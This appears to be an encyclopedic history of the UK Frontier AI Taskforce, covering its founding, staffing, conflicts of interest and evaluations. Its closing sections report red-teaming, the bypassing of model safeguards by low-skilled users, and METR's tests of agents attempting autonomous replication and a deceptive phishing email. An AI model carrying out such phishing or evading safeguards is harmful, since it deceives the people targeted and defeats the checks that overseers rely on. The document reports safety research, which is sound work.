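# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce: from Foundation Model Taskforce to AI Safety Institute

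## How the Taskforce began, and the rival views of its purpose

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a unit inside a British ministry that worked on the most capable artificial intelligence models during 2023. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million and a brief to build Britain's own AI capability. By the autumn its staff were mainly preparing to test companies' models for danger, and on 2 November 2023 the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The people involved never quite agreed on what it was for. Some wanted Britain to own and use the technology. Others wanted the state to check what private companies were building. Still others thought ministers were paying too much attention to a few very large models and too little to everyone else who might develop or use AI.

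The Taskforce's two names come from two technical terms. A foundation model is an AI model that learns from very large amounts of data and can then be used for many different tasks, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. Frontier AI is a narrower class. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, defines it as the general-purpose tools that "match or exceed today's most advanced capabilities", so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. A small language model that a hospital adapts to its own paperwork is a foundation model, but it is not frontier AI. An evaluation, the Taskforce's main instrument, is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. It may be a set of exam questions with marked answers, or it may involve specialists probing the system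 for days. The results are evidence about the model and do not license anyone to sell it.

### A start-up under Treasury rules

The idea for the Taskforce owed much to the government's own advisers. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that had advised ministers since 2019, sent them a memo arguing that large language models offered the state "strategic advantage and commercial benefit". Ministers announced a task force the following March in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of British foreign and security policy. They promised to bring officials and industry together to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models". The new body's first job would be to propose where to invest, and ministers did not mention testing models for danger in that passage.

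RUSI's *UK Integrated Review Refresh* dates the Refresh to 13 March 2023. The government published its White Paper on AI regulation on 29 March, which is where the Lords committee's later chronology begins. On 24 April the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the £100 million. On 18 June the government named as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor who had co-written an annual survey of the AI field since 2018. The government renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, and the Institute succeeded it on 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

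Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce, which had secured Britain's vaccine supply during the pandemic. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised the new chair the same "agility and delegated authority". But in its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as a start-up that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". It was functionally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose ministers answered to Parliament for it. The Permanent Secretary, DSIT's most senior civil servant, was its Accounting Officer, personally responsible for how the department spent public money. The Taskforce's spending went into DSIT's annual accounts and was subject to the usual Treasury controls.

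The Taskforce had, in effect, two lines of authority. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State. The civil servants who worked with his researchers answered to a Senior Responsible Officer in DSIT and, through that officer, to the Permanent Secretary, as ministers explained in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Hogarth could therefore take a problem directly to the Prime Minister, but someone else approved the spending. This access set the Taskforce apart from an ordinary team of officials, but these arrangements gave it no legal power over AI companies.

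### Owning and using the technology

Ministers made the case for national capability most fully in the UK government's April press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. Their argument was largely economic. They said research suggested that broad adoption of foundation models could triple the rate of national productivity growth, and they cited a forecast that global GDP would gain 7 per cent over a decade. They also said the technology might speed up diagnosis and the search for new drugs, and free teachers from tasks other than teaching.

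The £100 million was to go into "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". Using procurement in this way is a familiar kind of industrial policy, in which the state buys early and so gives domestic firms a market. Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months, by late October. The Taskforce was also meant to help direct about £900 million that the Treasury had set aside for an "exascale" supercomputer and a shared research facility for AI.

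The meaning of "sovereign" was less clear. Ministers put the word in inverted commas and did not say whether they meant a British-built model, British control over somebody else's model, or simply a stock of people and machines. The AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), a briefing note from the same month, made a better case for the ambition than the press release did. It pointed out that the cost of these models had left development to a few large companies, and warned of a technology gap that would grow harder to bridge the longer the state waited. In September, Hogarth raised a practical worry, asking whether officials who want to feed sensitive taxpayer data into a language model should send it to Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, or to a system the government controls.

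Hogarth put the cost of training a leading model at around $100 million, which would have used up most of the Taskforce's starting budget, and he expected companies to have billion-dollar computing clusters within a year. He thought the government might achieve much of the same result for far less by adapting an older, openly available model, but he called the matter an open question and saw no reason to hurry. The Lords committee reached a similar position in 2024. It advised against buying a model off the shelf, which it thought too risky, or building one from scratch, which it thought beyond the government's skills. It preferred that ministers explore commissioning a model from an outside developer and running it on secure government machines.

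Safety was part of the programme from the beginning. The AI Council listed seven functions for a national capability, and the first was a "proving ground" for rigorous testing of foundation models. Growth, adoption, open research and national security came lower on the list. Donelan said in April that safety and reliability were "exactly what this taskforce will prioritise", because businesses and the public would need to trust AI before they adopted it. On that reasoning, testing serves adoption, and a tester would look first at the systems that hospitals and schools were about to buy. Hogarth had different reasons for testing, which implied testing different models.

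### "Marking their own homework"

On 12 September 2023, Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was opening an inquiry into large language models. He said the core objective was "state capacity", meaning a government's own ability to understand a technology and act on it (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He compared the task to regulating fertility treatment. Another witness, Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, had reminded the committee that twelve years passed between the first birth by in vitro fertilisation in 1978 and the Act that regulated the field. Hogarth argued that Britain managed that change well because its universities and public bodies understood the science.

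Over the previous decade, some of the ablest AI academics had moved to private companies, because start-ups could raise the money they needed for computing and data. Hogarth named Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg at DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic. One result was that only the companies could judge whether the most advanced models were safe. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a "system card", a document that summarised its safety tests and its reasons for thinking release appropriate. Hogarth called this a really earnest effort, but OpenAI had both written the card and decided to release the model. For a technology of such consequence, he said, it was "not a tenable situation" for companies to go on marking their own homework.

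He then argued that the marker should be the state rather than a university or an auditor. A model that is good at writing software can help with a cyberattack, and one that is good at biology can make a biological attack easier. The people who know most about such attacks work for governments, and much of what they know is secret. Until then, he said, companies had been trying to work out the security implications of their products without any link to those experts, and the Taskforce would bring the two groups together.

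This is the strongest part of the argument, because neither side could do the work alone. Companies cannot consult classified assessments of what a hostile group lacks, and intelligence officials need researchers who know how to draw out a language model's abilities. Hogarth also argued that security affects ordinary life, citing the WannaCry ransomware attack, which he said cost £90 million and shut down processes at more than 80 National Health Service trusts.

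He also thought time was short. Developers had increased the computing power used for a single model by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and he believed it could grow up to a million-fold again in the next. Annual budgets and quarterly committees are poorly suited to growth that fast. But his argument left the companies in control of their models, which the Taskforce could examine only with the companies' consent.

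### Open models, and experts near the work

Two other witnesses at the same hearing welcomed the Taskforce but wanted a broader effort. Ben Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, a British company that released models for others to download and alter. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that, since the Taskforce began, France had put €40 million into open-source development and €500 million into smaller-scale work on language models. Abu Dhabi had paid for an open model, released the week before, that he said rivalled one of the models behind ChatGPT. Britain, he said, was meanwhile concentrating on systems from "two, three or maybe four companies" near San Francisco.

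Brooks argued that most uses of AI across the economy would need small models rather than one of that size. A firm or a hospital could run a small model on its own machines, inspect it for faults and adapt it without sending its data abroad. He therefore asked for sustained investment in computing, research and standards across the whole field, and for ministers to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy.

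Stability AI stood to gain from such a programme, and Hogarth pointed out that opening up a model is often a business strategy. His more serious objection was that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly, and people had already altered open image models to produce child sexual abuse material. Brooks agreed that the risks were serious and that the largest models might develop dangerous abilities, and he expected that developers would one day have to evaluate them robustly before release. But he thought the Taskforce's focus was out of proportion, because its new name excluded, more or less by definition, the small models that he thought most people would use.

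Neil Lawrence criticised how the Taskforce was organised. Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had led the AI Council's April briefing and had earlier applied machine learning to Amazon's supply chain. He described two ways an organisation can absorb a new technology. It can place experts "close to the coalface", in the teams that own and understand a problem, as Amazon did, or it can gather them in a central group. A central group brings in deep expertise quickly, Lawrence said, but struggles to spread it further.

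The Taskforce was a central group. Lawrence's analysis suggests that this was the right design if its purpose was to understand a few very large models quickly, though it was probably the wrong one for improving public services. Lawrence had chaired a group that collected ideas for the Taskforce on DSIT's behalf, and some of the most instructive came from work with teams such as government call centres. None of the group's ideas concerned defence, because people in that field are hard to reach from outside.

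That led Lawrence to ask why, if security was the priority, the work was not in the Ministry of Defence. The United States had just set up its own task force under its Deputy Secretary of Defense. Lawrence would also have approached Canada early, because he thought Washington could ignore Britain or Canada alone but not both together. Hogarth's evidence contains a partial answer to Lawrence's question. The cyber and biological threats he described are largely the business of the intelligence agencies and national security staff, whom he had already brought in as advisers. A science ministry may also find it easier to recruit academics. But a unit that dealt only with security had no very obvious reason to sit in a department for innovation, and the arrangement made most sense while the Taskforce kept its other aims.

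Lawrence was also uneasy about the attention that the £100 million was attracting. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, spends about £7 billion a year. He had advised the government for seven years, and admitted to feeling "a little annoyed" when Hogarth said it lacked expertise. He complained that existing investments, including £30 million for a research hub on responsible AI, had gone almost unnoticed.

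### How safety came first

Hogarth told the peers that when he took the job, ministers asked him to build a research team quickly and help the government find "appropriate guardrails". The change of direction therefore dates from June, and the new name in September confirmed it. Sunak had announced on 7 June that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety, and when the government appointed Hogarth eleven days later, it made safety research "a key focus" for the months before the summit. Ministers were still interested in the other programme. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported the appointment alongside the hopes of the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, that AI in public services might help to pay for tax cuts.

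By 7 September Hogarth was describing the mission as building a team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". His progress report covered advisers, researchers, partner organisations and computing, but did not mention the pilots in public services, which were due within seven weeks. Daily work had moved away from the April programme, but when ministers reported to Parliament on 19 September they still listed stronger national capability and public-sector uses among the Taskforce's aims.

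At the September hearing, Baroness Harding asked Hogarth whether the Taskforce was there to reduce risks and not to create opportunities for the country. "No, not at all," he replied. "It is a sequencing challenge." He said that people inside the leading companies had begun to warn about cyber and biological dangers, and that ignoring them could do serious harm. Once the government had understood and begun to deal with those dangers, it could "really start to think about the opportunities". In the meantime, the Taskforce would start building capacity in other areas. The summit was seven weeks away, and his experience of start-ups had taught him that people who try to do everything at once tend to get nothing done.

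Doing the work in sequence was a sensible way to manage ten researchers against a deadline, but it fulfilled the Taskforce's purpose only if the second stage followed. The Taskforce never took on that stage. When the Institute took over in November, public-sector adoption and the strengthening of British capability stayed in DSIT as policy work. Whether or not Hogarth foresaw this, the two stages had become separate jobs for different teams.

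The committee raised the matter with the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, on 28 November. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, asked whether the government wanted Britain to be a centre for safety or to profit from the technology. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that Camrose called this a false dichotomy, because people would not adopt AI they could not trust. Stowell accepted this but pressed him to admit that the emphasis had moved to "safety first" since the White Paper in March. "I do acknowledge that," said Camrose, who added that the change was more in tone than in substance. He had no decision to report on a sovereign language model. He said the government saw the advantages in principle but would wait for evidence, and that departments were working out their own approaches to AI.

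Peers also asked about two disbanded advisory bodies. DSIT had disbanded the AI Council in July, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit for responsible data use, was disbanded in September. Camrose said that their members' terms had ended and that quarterly meetings were too slow for the subject. That may well be so, but the government had disbanded two groups with broad remits in the months when the Taskforce was taking on a narrow one.

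In its report of 2 February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the government was "not striking the right balance between innovation and risk" and that attention had shifted "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". The committee wanted ministers to return to the ambitions of their earlier AI strategy, fund responsible innovation, and appoint ethicists and social scientists to advise the Institute. Stowell warned in a statement against missing opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks" (Silicon UK, 2024, *Lords*).

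The committee argued that safety itself would suffer without a domestic AI industry, because the country would in time run short of testers. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, a company that develops open AI tools, had told peers that the skills people gain on commercial models are often the ones that safety work needs. The Royal Academy of Engineering thought the country would also lose influence over international standards. The argument is plausible, but it rested on testimony, some of it from organisations with a stake in a larger industry.

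The charge of imbalance also looks weaker when judged by the budget rather than by ministers' speeches. By the end of November 2023 ministers had promised about £1.4 billion for computing, compared with some £400 million for the Institute up to 2030. The government's Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean, told the inquiry that the work had remained balanced regardless of the rhetoric, and the committee listed several programmes that supported this. The narrower focus was confined to the Taskforce and ministers' rhetoric. Tech Monitor reported that the criticism surprised some in the industry because they regarded Britain as unusually reluctant to legislate on AI.

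The committee still wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, because it thought relying on the voluntary commitments of a few firms would be "naïve". On this point, peers who thought the government too preoccupied with safety wanted to go further than the government did. The committee defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage. It judged one unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out, and was troubled that nobody had agreed on the warning signs. Donelan replied to the committee's follow-up letter in May 2024, telling Stowell that the strategy was balanced (Donelan, 2024). By then the committee was pressing ministers hardest on copyright and market competition.

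## Recruiting experts and choosing advisers

Hogarth's case for the Taskforce depended on the state employing people who could assess what a model could do. In June 2023 DSIT had one such person, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience of frontier AI and had paused a PhD that April to advise Michelle Donelan. In his first progress report, Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had said in May that there was "no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth meant to prove Schmidt wrong by hiring "at start-up speed".

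### Adding up years of experience

Hogarth judged the hiring by a single number, the research team's total years of frontier AI experience. The Frontier AI Taskforce put the total at more than 50 on 7 September and announced on 30 October that it had reached 150. Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), gave a figure of 168 for January.

Headcounts are harder to find. Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023 that he had ten people. DSIT gave a figure of 14 in an undated parliamentary answer, apparently from October, which the website Parallel Parliament republished. By 5 February 2024 the Institute had 23 technical researchers.

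| Date | Total years | Researchers | Average years |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | over 50 | 10 | about 5 |
| October 2023 | 150 | 14 | about 11 |
| January–February 2024 | 168 | 23 | about 7 |

The October figure looks odd because, if both headcounts are right, four more people added 100 years of experience, or 25 years each. By comparison, Geoffrey Irving, whom Hogarth introduced in February as one of the world's leading AI safety researchers, had spent eight years in machine learning. The 150-year total probably covered different people from the headcount, including part-time academics or advisers whom DSIT did not count as its own researchers. None of the three progress reports defines frontier experience or lists who counted towards the total, so outsiders could not check it.

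The measure also favoured long careers over good ones. Irving had co-led a team at Google Brain and led others at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, yet he would have added less to the total than an academic with ten unremarkable years in the field. The measure did not reflect what the team produced, how many hours its members worked or how long they stayed. The last two mattered a good deal for several of the best-known recruits.

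Yarin Gal, the first research director, ran a machine learning group at Oxford and kept his post there as an associate professor. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the Bletchley summit, in a role BusinessCloud described as consultative. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led an ethics and accountability team at Twitter, joined in October to work on AI's effects on society. She was also a fellow at Harvard and chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which she had co-founded.

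By 5 February Krueger had returned to academia and advocacy after six months. Chowdhury had left after little more than three months, partly to concentrate on her other projects. Hogarth thanked them both and said the Institute would find other ways of working with Chowdhury. The total rose by 18 years in the same period, so it does not show that the Taskforce had lost two of the four researchers it had publicised most.

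Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI, resigned in October 2023 to join the government, taking what Perrigo (2024), in *Jade Leung*, called "a big pay cut". She became the Institute's chief technology officer and still held the post in May 2026, when she was also advising the Prime Minister. She specialised in regulation and safety protocols rather than building models, so her appointment is better evidence that the government could attract and keep a senior person from a leading company than that it could hire the engineers who train the models.

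The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, was an official rather than a researcher. He had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office in Downing Street and, before that, led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Hogarth valued his record of recruiting and his knowledge of the civil service, whose vocabulary Hogarth admitted he was still learning. Most of the people working on AI in DSIT were also officials. The department had about 120 staff in dedicated AI teams by December 2023, and judging by the headcounts above, only a small share of them can have been researchers.

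It is less clear how many of the researchers came from frontier AI companies. In September the Taskforce listed five of their former employers. Two were companies, DeepMind and Microsoft. The other three, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI, were non-profit or academic groups, whose staff presumably gave up less to join a ministry. Irving's move from Google DeepMind is therefore better evidence that the government could recruit from frontier companies. When Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring in July, one potential recruit told them they might get some good people but probably never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving joined seven months later as a research director, alongside Gal and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience.

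The team kept growing. In February Hogarth aimed for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year, and in May the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reported over 30. The report did not give the team's total years of experience, which Hogarth had called the "core KPI" three months earlier.

### Pay and the £100 million

Hogarth's account of how hard it was to recruit changed over the autumn. In TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), published on 7 September, he said that neither budget nor competition from large companies had been a barrier, because a community of researchers had been waiting for a chance to do public service. Five days later he told the peers that recruits were being offered "10 times that amount to stay in the private sector". By 30 October he was saying that persuading leading researchers to join had been the Taskforce's hardest task so far. He said that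 companies also offered prestige and a chance to learn, and that the government could compete only "on mission".

These statements are compatible if some people were willing to join, but only a few. A sense of public duty might attract enough people for a team of ten but not for a team of a hundred, and Hogarth had announced in September that he wanted to grow the team by "another order of magnitude".

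Later figures support Hogarth's account of the pay gap. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year, and many had turned down packages worth several million dollars. Ten times the top salary is £1.45 million, or just under $2 million, so the gap for those recruits was at least as wide as he had described. The Institute nevertheless had roughly 100 employees, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and companies. Recruiting was still a challenge, and some staff called their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they expected to leave.

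At the September hearing, Baroness Harding asked how Hogarth intended to spend the £100 million. He said it was going mainly on recruiting expert researchers. "I know AI researchers are very expensive," she said, "but £100 million does buy you quite a lot of them." Her scepticism was reasonable, because even at the 2026 maximum salary, ten researchers would cost less than £1.5 million a year and 23 would cost about £3.3 million. Baroness Stowell asked whether he really meant that the whole sum would go on salaries, and Hogarth said he was describing only the first eleven weeks.

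The Taskforce's actual spending is difficult to trace. The performance report and financial review in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)'s *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) break down the core department's spending by Estimate line, the broad headings under which Parliament approves money. They list £1,960 million for Science and Research but give no separate figure for the Taskforce or the Institute. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request states that the Bletchley summit cost the department £27.7 million that year, but does not link that sum to the Taskforce's budget. These documents do not show how much of the £100 million the Taskforce had spent when it became the Institute, or how much of that went on researchers.

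### Seven advisers

The Taskforce announced the first seven members of its advisory board on 7 September. Two were AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning. He later chaired the international scientific report that resulted from the Bletchley summit. Paul Christiano had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as their developers intend, and had co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

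Three of the advisers came from the security side of government: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser; and Alex van Someren, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security and a former venture capital investor. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP, chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Matt Clifford, co-founder of the investment company Entrepreneur First, was vice chair and was also helping to organise the summit as one of the Prime Minister's two representatives.

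Hogarth chose this mix because several of the risks involved national security, and he wanted AI researchers and security officials to work together. He believed Bengio, Christiano, Keast-Butler and Collins had never sat on an advisory board together before.

The public record lists the board's members but contains little about what they then did. BusinessCloud reported that they were to give "evidence-based advice" in their own fields. Stokes-Lampard told the University of Birmingham, where she is a professor, that she hoped to offer practical insight into how health and care work. In October an MP asked for the Taskforce's terms of reference. Answering for the government in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, Scully (2023) said only that the Taskforce would "drive forward critical work on AI safety and research", and called it by a name that ministers had dropped seven weeks earlier.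 In May 2024 Hogarth thanked the board's members for their support over the past year but mentioned no advice they had given or decision they had changed. The board may have been useful in private, especially in helping the Taskforce gain access to GCHQ.

Harding thought the board's membership was too narrow because it included no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She answered Hogarth's example of fertility treatment by noting that Mary Warnock, who led the inquiry behind that law, "was a philosopher, not a biologist". Harding had spent months on the Online Safety Bill and wanted to know who would consider harm to vulnerable people in everyday life. She also doubted that a team of AI researchers could design guardrails, because she thought the great innovations of modern science happen where disciplines meet.

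Hogarth asked for patience, as he was eleven weeks into the job and would be appointing more members. He said Stokes-Lampard could speak for patients who consult ChatGPT before seeing their doctor. He answered the criticism that the group came from a single discipline by saying that connecting AI researchers with security experts was a first step towards making it more diverse.

That reply deals with only part of the objection. Security officials bring a second discipline, but they are trained to think about hostile states and criminals, and Harding was asking about the ordinary use of a product by people who mean no harm. The Taskforce partly addressed her concern through its staffing. It had already arranged for the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on how the public might govern new technology, to join on secondment and develop tests of social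 effects. Chowdhury's appointment added to this work, and after she left, Summerfield took charge of research on societal impacts. The balance of the board seems to have changed less. In May 2024 Hogarth still described the board as made up of "National Security, technical and other specialists".

### Conflicts of interest

Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies before he took the unpaid job. He told the peers that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, DSIT's Permanent Secretary, and agreed to sell those that overlapped with the Taskforce's work. He said there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid post and then giving up valuable shares. Stowell suggested that DSIT publish the arrangements, for his protection as much as anyone's, and Hogarth welcomed the idea.

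In a letter to Stowell on 19 October, Munby (2023) explained that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and publishing it "would not be appropriate". She summarised the procedure without naming any company and offered a meeting.

MPs returned to the matter on 13 December, when Munby described the method more fully, as recorded in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Officials first defined the scope of the Taskforce, and Hogarth then had to sell every holding within it at its value on the date of his appointment. Munby would not give running updates on individual shareholdings, because news of a large sale could move the price of a private company. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, concluded that the committee would just have to take her word for it. Munby replied that this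 "is ultimately how the conflicts of interest process in Government usually works".

Donelan gave the committee a more general defence. She said so few people understood frontier AI that, by some accounts, they would fit in one train carriage, and that anyone worth hiring was bound to have a conflict of interest. She was probably right, but if conflicts are unavoidable, the public has more reason to see how officials manage them.

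The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) eventually published the main terms in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. The version updated in February 2025 lists four investments directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth had sold the first three at their June 2023 price and arranged to receive no personal gain from the fourth. He had also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and to share no confidential information with his outside businesses. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment fund he co-founded, but took no part in its decisions about companies within the Institute's scope.

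These safeguards are serious, and they cost him a great deal of money. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion. The fixed price also mattered because the sales were slow. Munby still described them as incomplete in December 2023, after the Taskforce had ceased to exist.

Much depended, though, on which companies officials considered in scope. They excluded Faculty, a British AI company in which Hogarth also held shares, although the Taskforce had made it a partner by October. Hogarth sold those shares too, so no harm followed, but nobody outside the department could have questioned the decision in 2023. Commercial sensitivity does not fully explain the secrecy, since DSIT could have named the companies without disclosing the value of the shares, as it later did.

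Other members also attracted criticism. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), an investigation by the campaigning non-profit The Citizens, described the Taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest". It noted that Clifford's company had raised money from two of DeepMind's founders, and that Bengio's institute had received about $10 million from Google over several years. It also listed about $2.3 million in grants to Krueger from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much research on AI risk.

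The investigation conflated several kinds of connection. A research grant does not give a scientist a stake in a company's share price. Sharing a funder's view of AI risk is a bias of outlook, and choosing a wider range of advisers would counter it better than selling shares. Clifford's link to DeepMind's founders was closer to an ordinary business interest, because they had invested in his company and the Taskforce intended to test their models.

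Christiano's position raised the most specific question about conflicts of interest. In the same progress report, the Taskforce named him as an adviser and ARC Evals, part of the centre he had co-founded, as a partner. It had good reason to choose ARC Evals, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, because few other groups had such experience. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI until 2021. Byline Times asked DSIT what its conflicts policy meant in practice for the board and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but received no reply (*Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, 2023).

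Munby told MPs in December that her department had extended its checks to other members of the Taskforce, adjusting them to each person's influence on policy. She did not discuss individual cases, and neither her evidence nor the progress reports show whether Christiano had a part in choosing ARC Evals or recused himself from discussions of its work.

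## What the Taskforce tested and what the results showed

The Taskforce's own research team was still small, so outside organisations did much of the testing. It announced its first partners eight weeks before the Bletchley summit and had 11 by 30 October 2023. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, was to assess risks "just beyond the frontier" with help from Redwood Research and RAND. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, studied cyber-attacks under Heidy Khlaaf, who had earlier led a safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. The Center for AI Safety was to bring in the wider scientific community. Two days before the summit, the Taskforce added Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and OpenMined, which builds software for sharing access to them. The other four partners were Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific and the Collective Intelligence Project.

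The results went into ten-minute demonstrations on 1 November, the first day of the summit. The demonstrations covered misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. On 9 February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) published summaries of the main findings. It described much of the work as its own, although it did not exist at the time of the demonstrations. Some of the research came from partners working alone.

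### Four kinds of test

The Institute also set out four ways of testing a model. An automated question set takes the fewest resources and gives a broad but shallow picture of what a model knows, which helps testers decide where to look more closely. In red-teaming, specialists then try to draw out the model's dangerous abilities and break its safeguards. A human uplift study compares how well people carry out a harmful task with a model and with existing tools such as internet search. An agent evaluation tests an AI agent, which plans and takes a series of actions with little human input, by giving it a goal and tools such as a web browser.

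Only uplift studies measure the difference a model makes to an attacker. A model that can output a dangerous procedure adds very little if anyone can find the same procedure with a search engine. Uplift studies are slow because researchers need enough volunteers to compare one group with another. In February 2024 the Institute said it wanted to run them, and it did not describe any of the Bletchley findings as results of one.

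The Institute kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the results. That is a fair reason, but the confidentiality meant outsiders could not repeat the Institute's experiments or see how staff had marked the answers.

### What the models offered an attacker

Trail of Bits broke a cyber-attack into stages and each stage into tasks, such as finding a weakness in a system or getting data out of it. Its specialists then scored language models on each task against an expert's performance. They concluded that the models of the day might make a novice more capable, or at least faster, on a limited number of tasks.

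The scores came from expert judgement, and nobody measured how novices did without a model, so the scores do not measure how much a model adds. A model might do half as well as an expert and still be useless to a beginner who could have downloaded a ready-made tool. The Institute's example was also rather odd. Researchers had asked a model to invent a social media persona for a simulated network. The result was very convincing, and someone could have produced thousands more with little effort, but this finding is about disinformation and has little bearing on whether a novice can break into a computer.

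A second piece of work compared models with web search. In many cases the two gave users broadly the same information, though the models were sometimes faster. The AI Safety Institute thought models might help people more than search for some uses, because they can coach a user by answering follow-up questions, such as why a particular step went wrong. But the models were also often wrong, and might leave a novice worse off. The Institute gave no figures and did not identify the tasks, so the finding is best treated as a reasonable hypothesis for a later uplift study to test.

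The most striking result on misuse came from the in-house team, which tested a series of models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5 per cent in 2021 to 60 per cent in 2023. Chance cannot explain a rise of that size, since the margin of error on a score of 60 per cent from 101 questions is roughly ten points either way. Without a human score for comparison, however, the result does not show whether the models were still behind specialists or had already overtaken them. Nor does it show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work, where much of the difficulty is practical.

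Work with Faculty found that people with relatively little skill could get past the safeguards that developers had built to prevent misuse.

### Diplomat or historian

For the demonstration on societal harm, the Taskforce studied bias. It first repeated an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues from earlier in 2023, which had found that image models reproduce and amplify stereotypes. The team used the same prompts on a newer and wider range of models and took the first 12 images from each. Image quality had improved, but the bias remained. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly images of people who were not white.

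In the second experiment, which was new, researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with different school interests, hobbies and personalities, and varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations. They set up a language model as the teenager's "friend", as some commercial apps do, and had it recommend a career. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13 per cent of the time and historian 74 per cent.

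This was probably the best designed of the government's own experiments. Researchers changed only the parents' wealth, so that must account for the difference. A family could also measure the harm in money, because the two careers pay differently. However, the Institute published the result for only one profile and one model, and called it an example. It did not give an average across all the profiles, so readers cannot tell whether the gap was typical or the widest the team found.

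The experiment also partly answers Baroness Harding's question about everyday harm. It needed no classified knowledge, and the fault it exposed is as likely to matter in a small model inside a careers app as in the most advanced system.

### Agents that planned, lied and got stuck

METR's contribution is the easiest to check because the researchers published their tasks, results and transcripts. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Taskforce adviser Paul Christiano, describes tests of four agents the researchers built from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. They wanted to know how close such agents were to surviving on their own, which would mean earning money, buying computing power, installing copies of themselves and changing course when a plan failed. They gave the agents 12 tasks they considered easier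 than that. Nine of the 48 attempts succeeded, all on four simple tasks such as finding a password in a set of files or looking up a vote count on Wikipedia.

Phishing was among the hardest tasks. The agent had to send a deceptive email to obtain the university login of a student who had agreed to take part. In the run that METR described at length, the agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of the login page, and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong item on a web-hosting company's site.

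The Institute's account of the Bletchley demonstration describes a more competent attack than METR's paper does. In the Institute's account, the agent researched the right student and drafted an email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from. The agent in METR's paper already had an email account, so the two descriptions almost certainly concern different runs. The Institute did say that it had shown some unpublished work, but it referred readers to METR's paper for further details.

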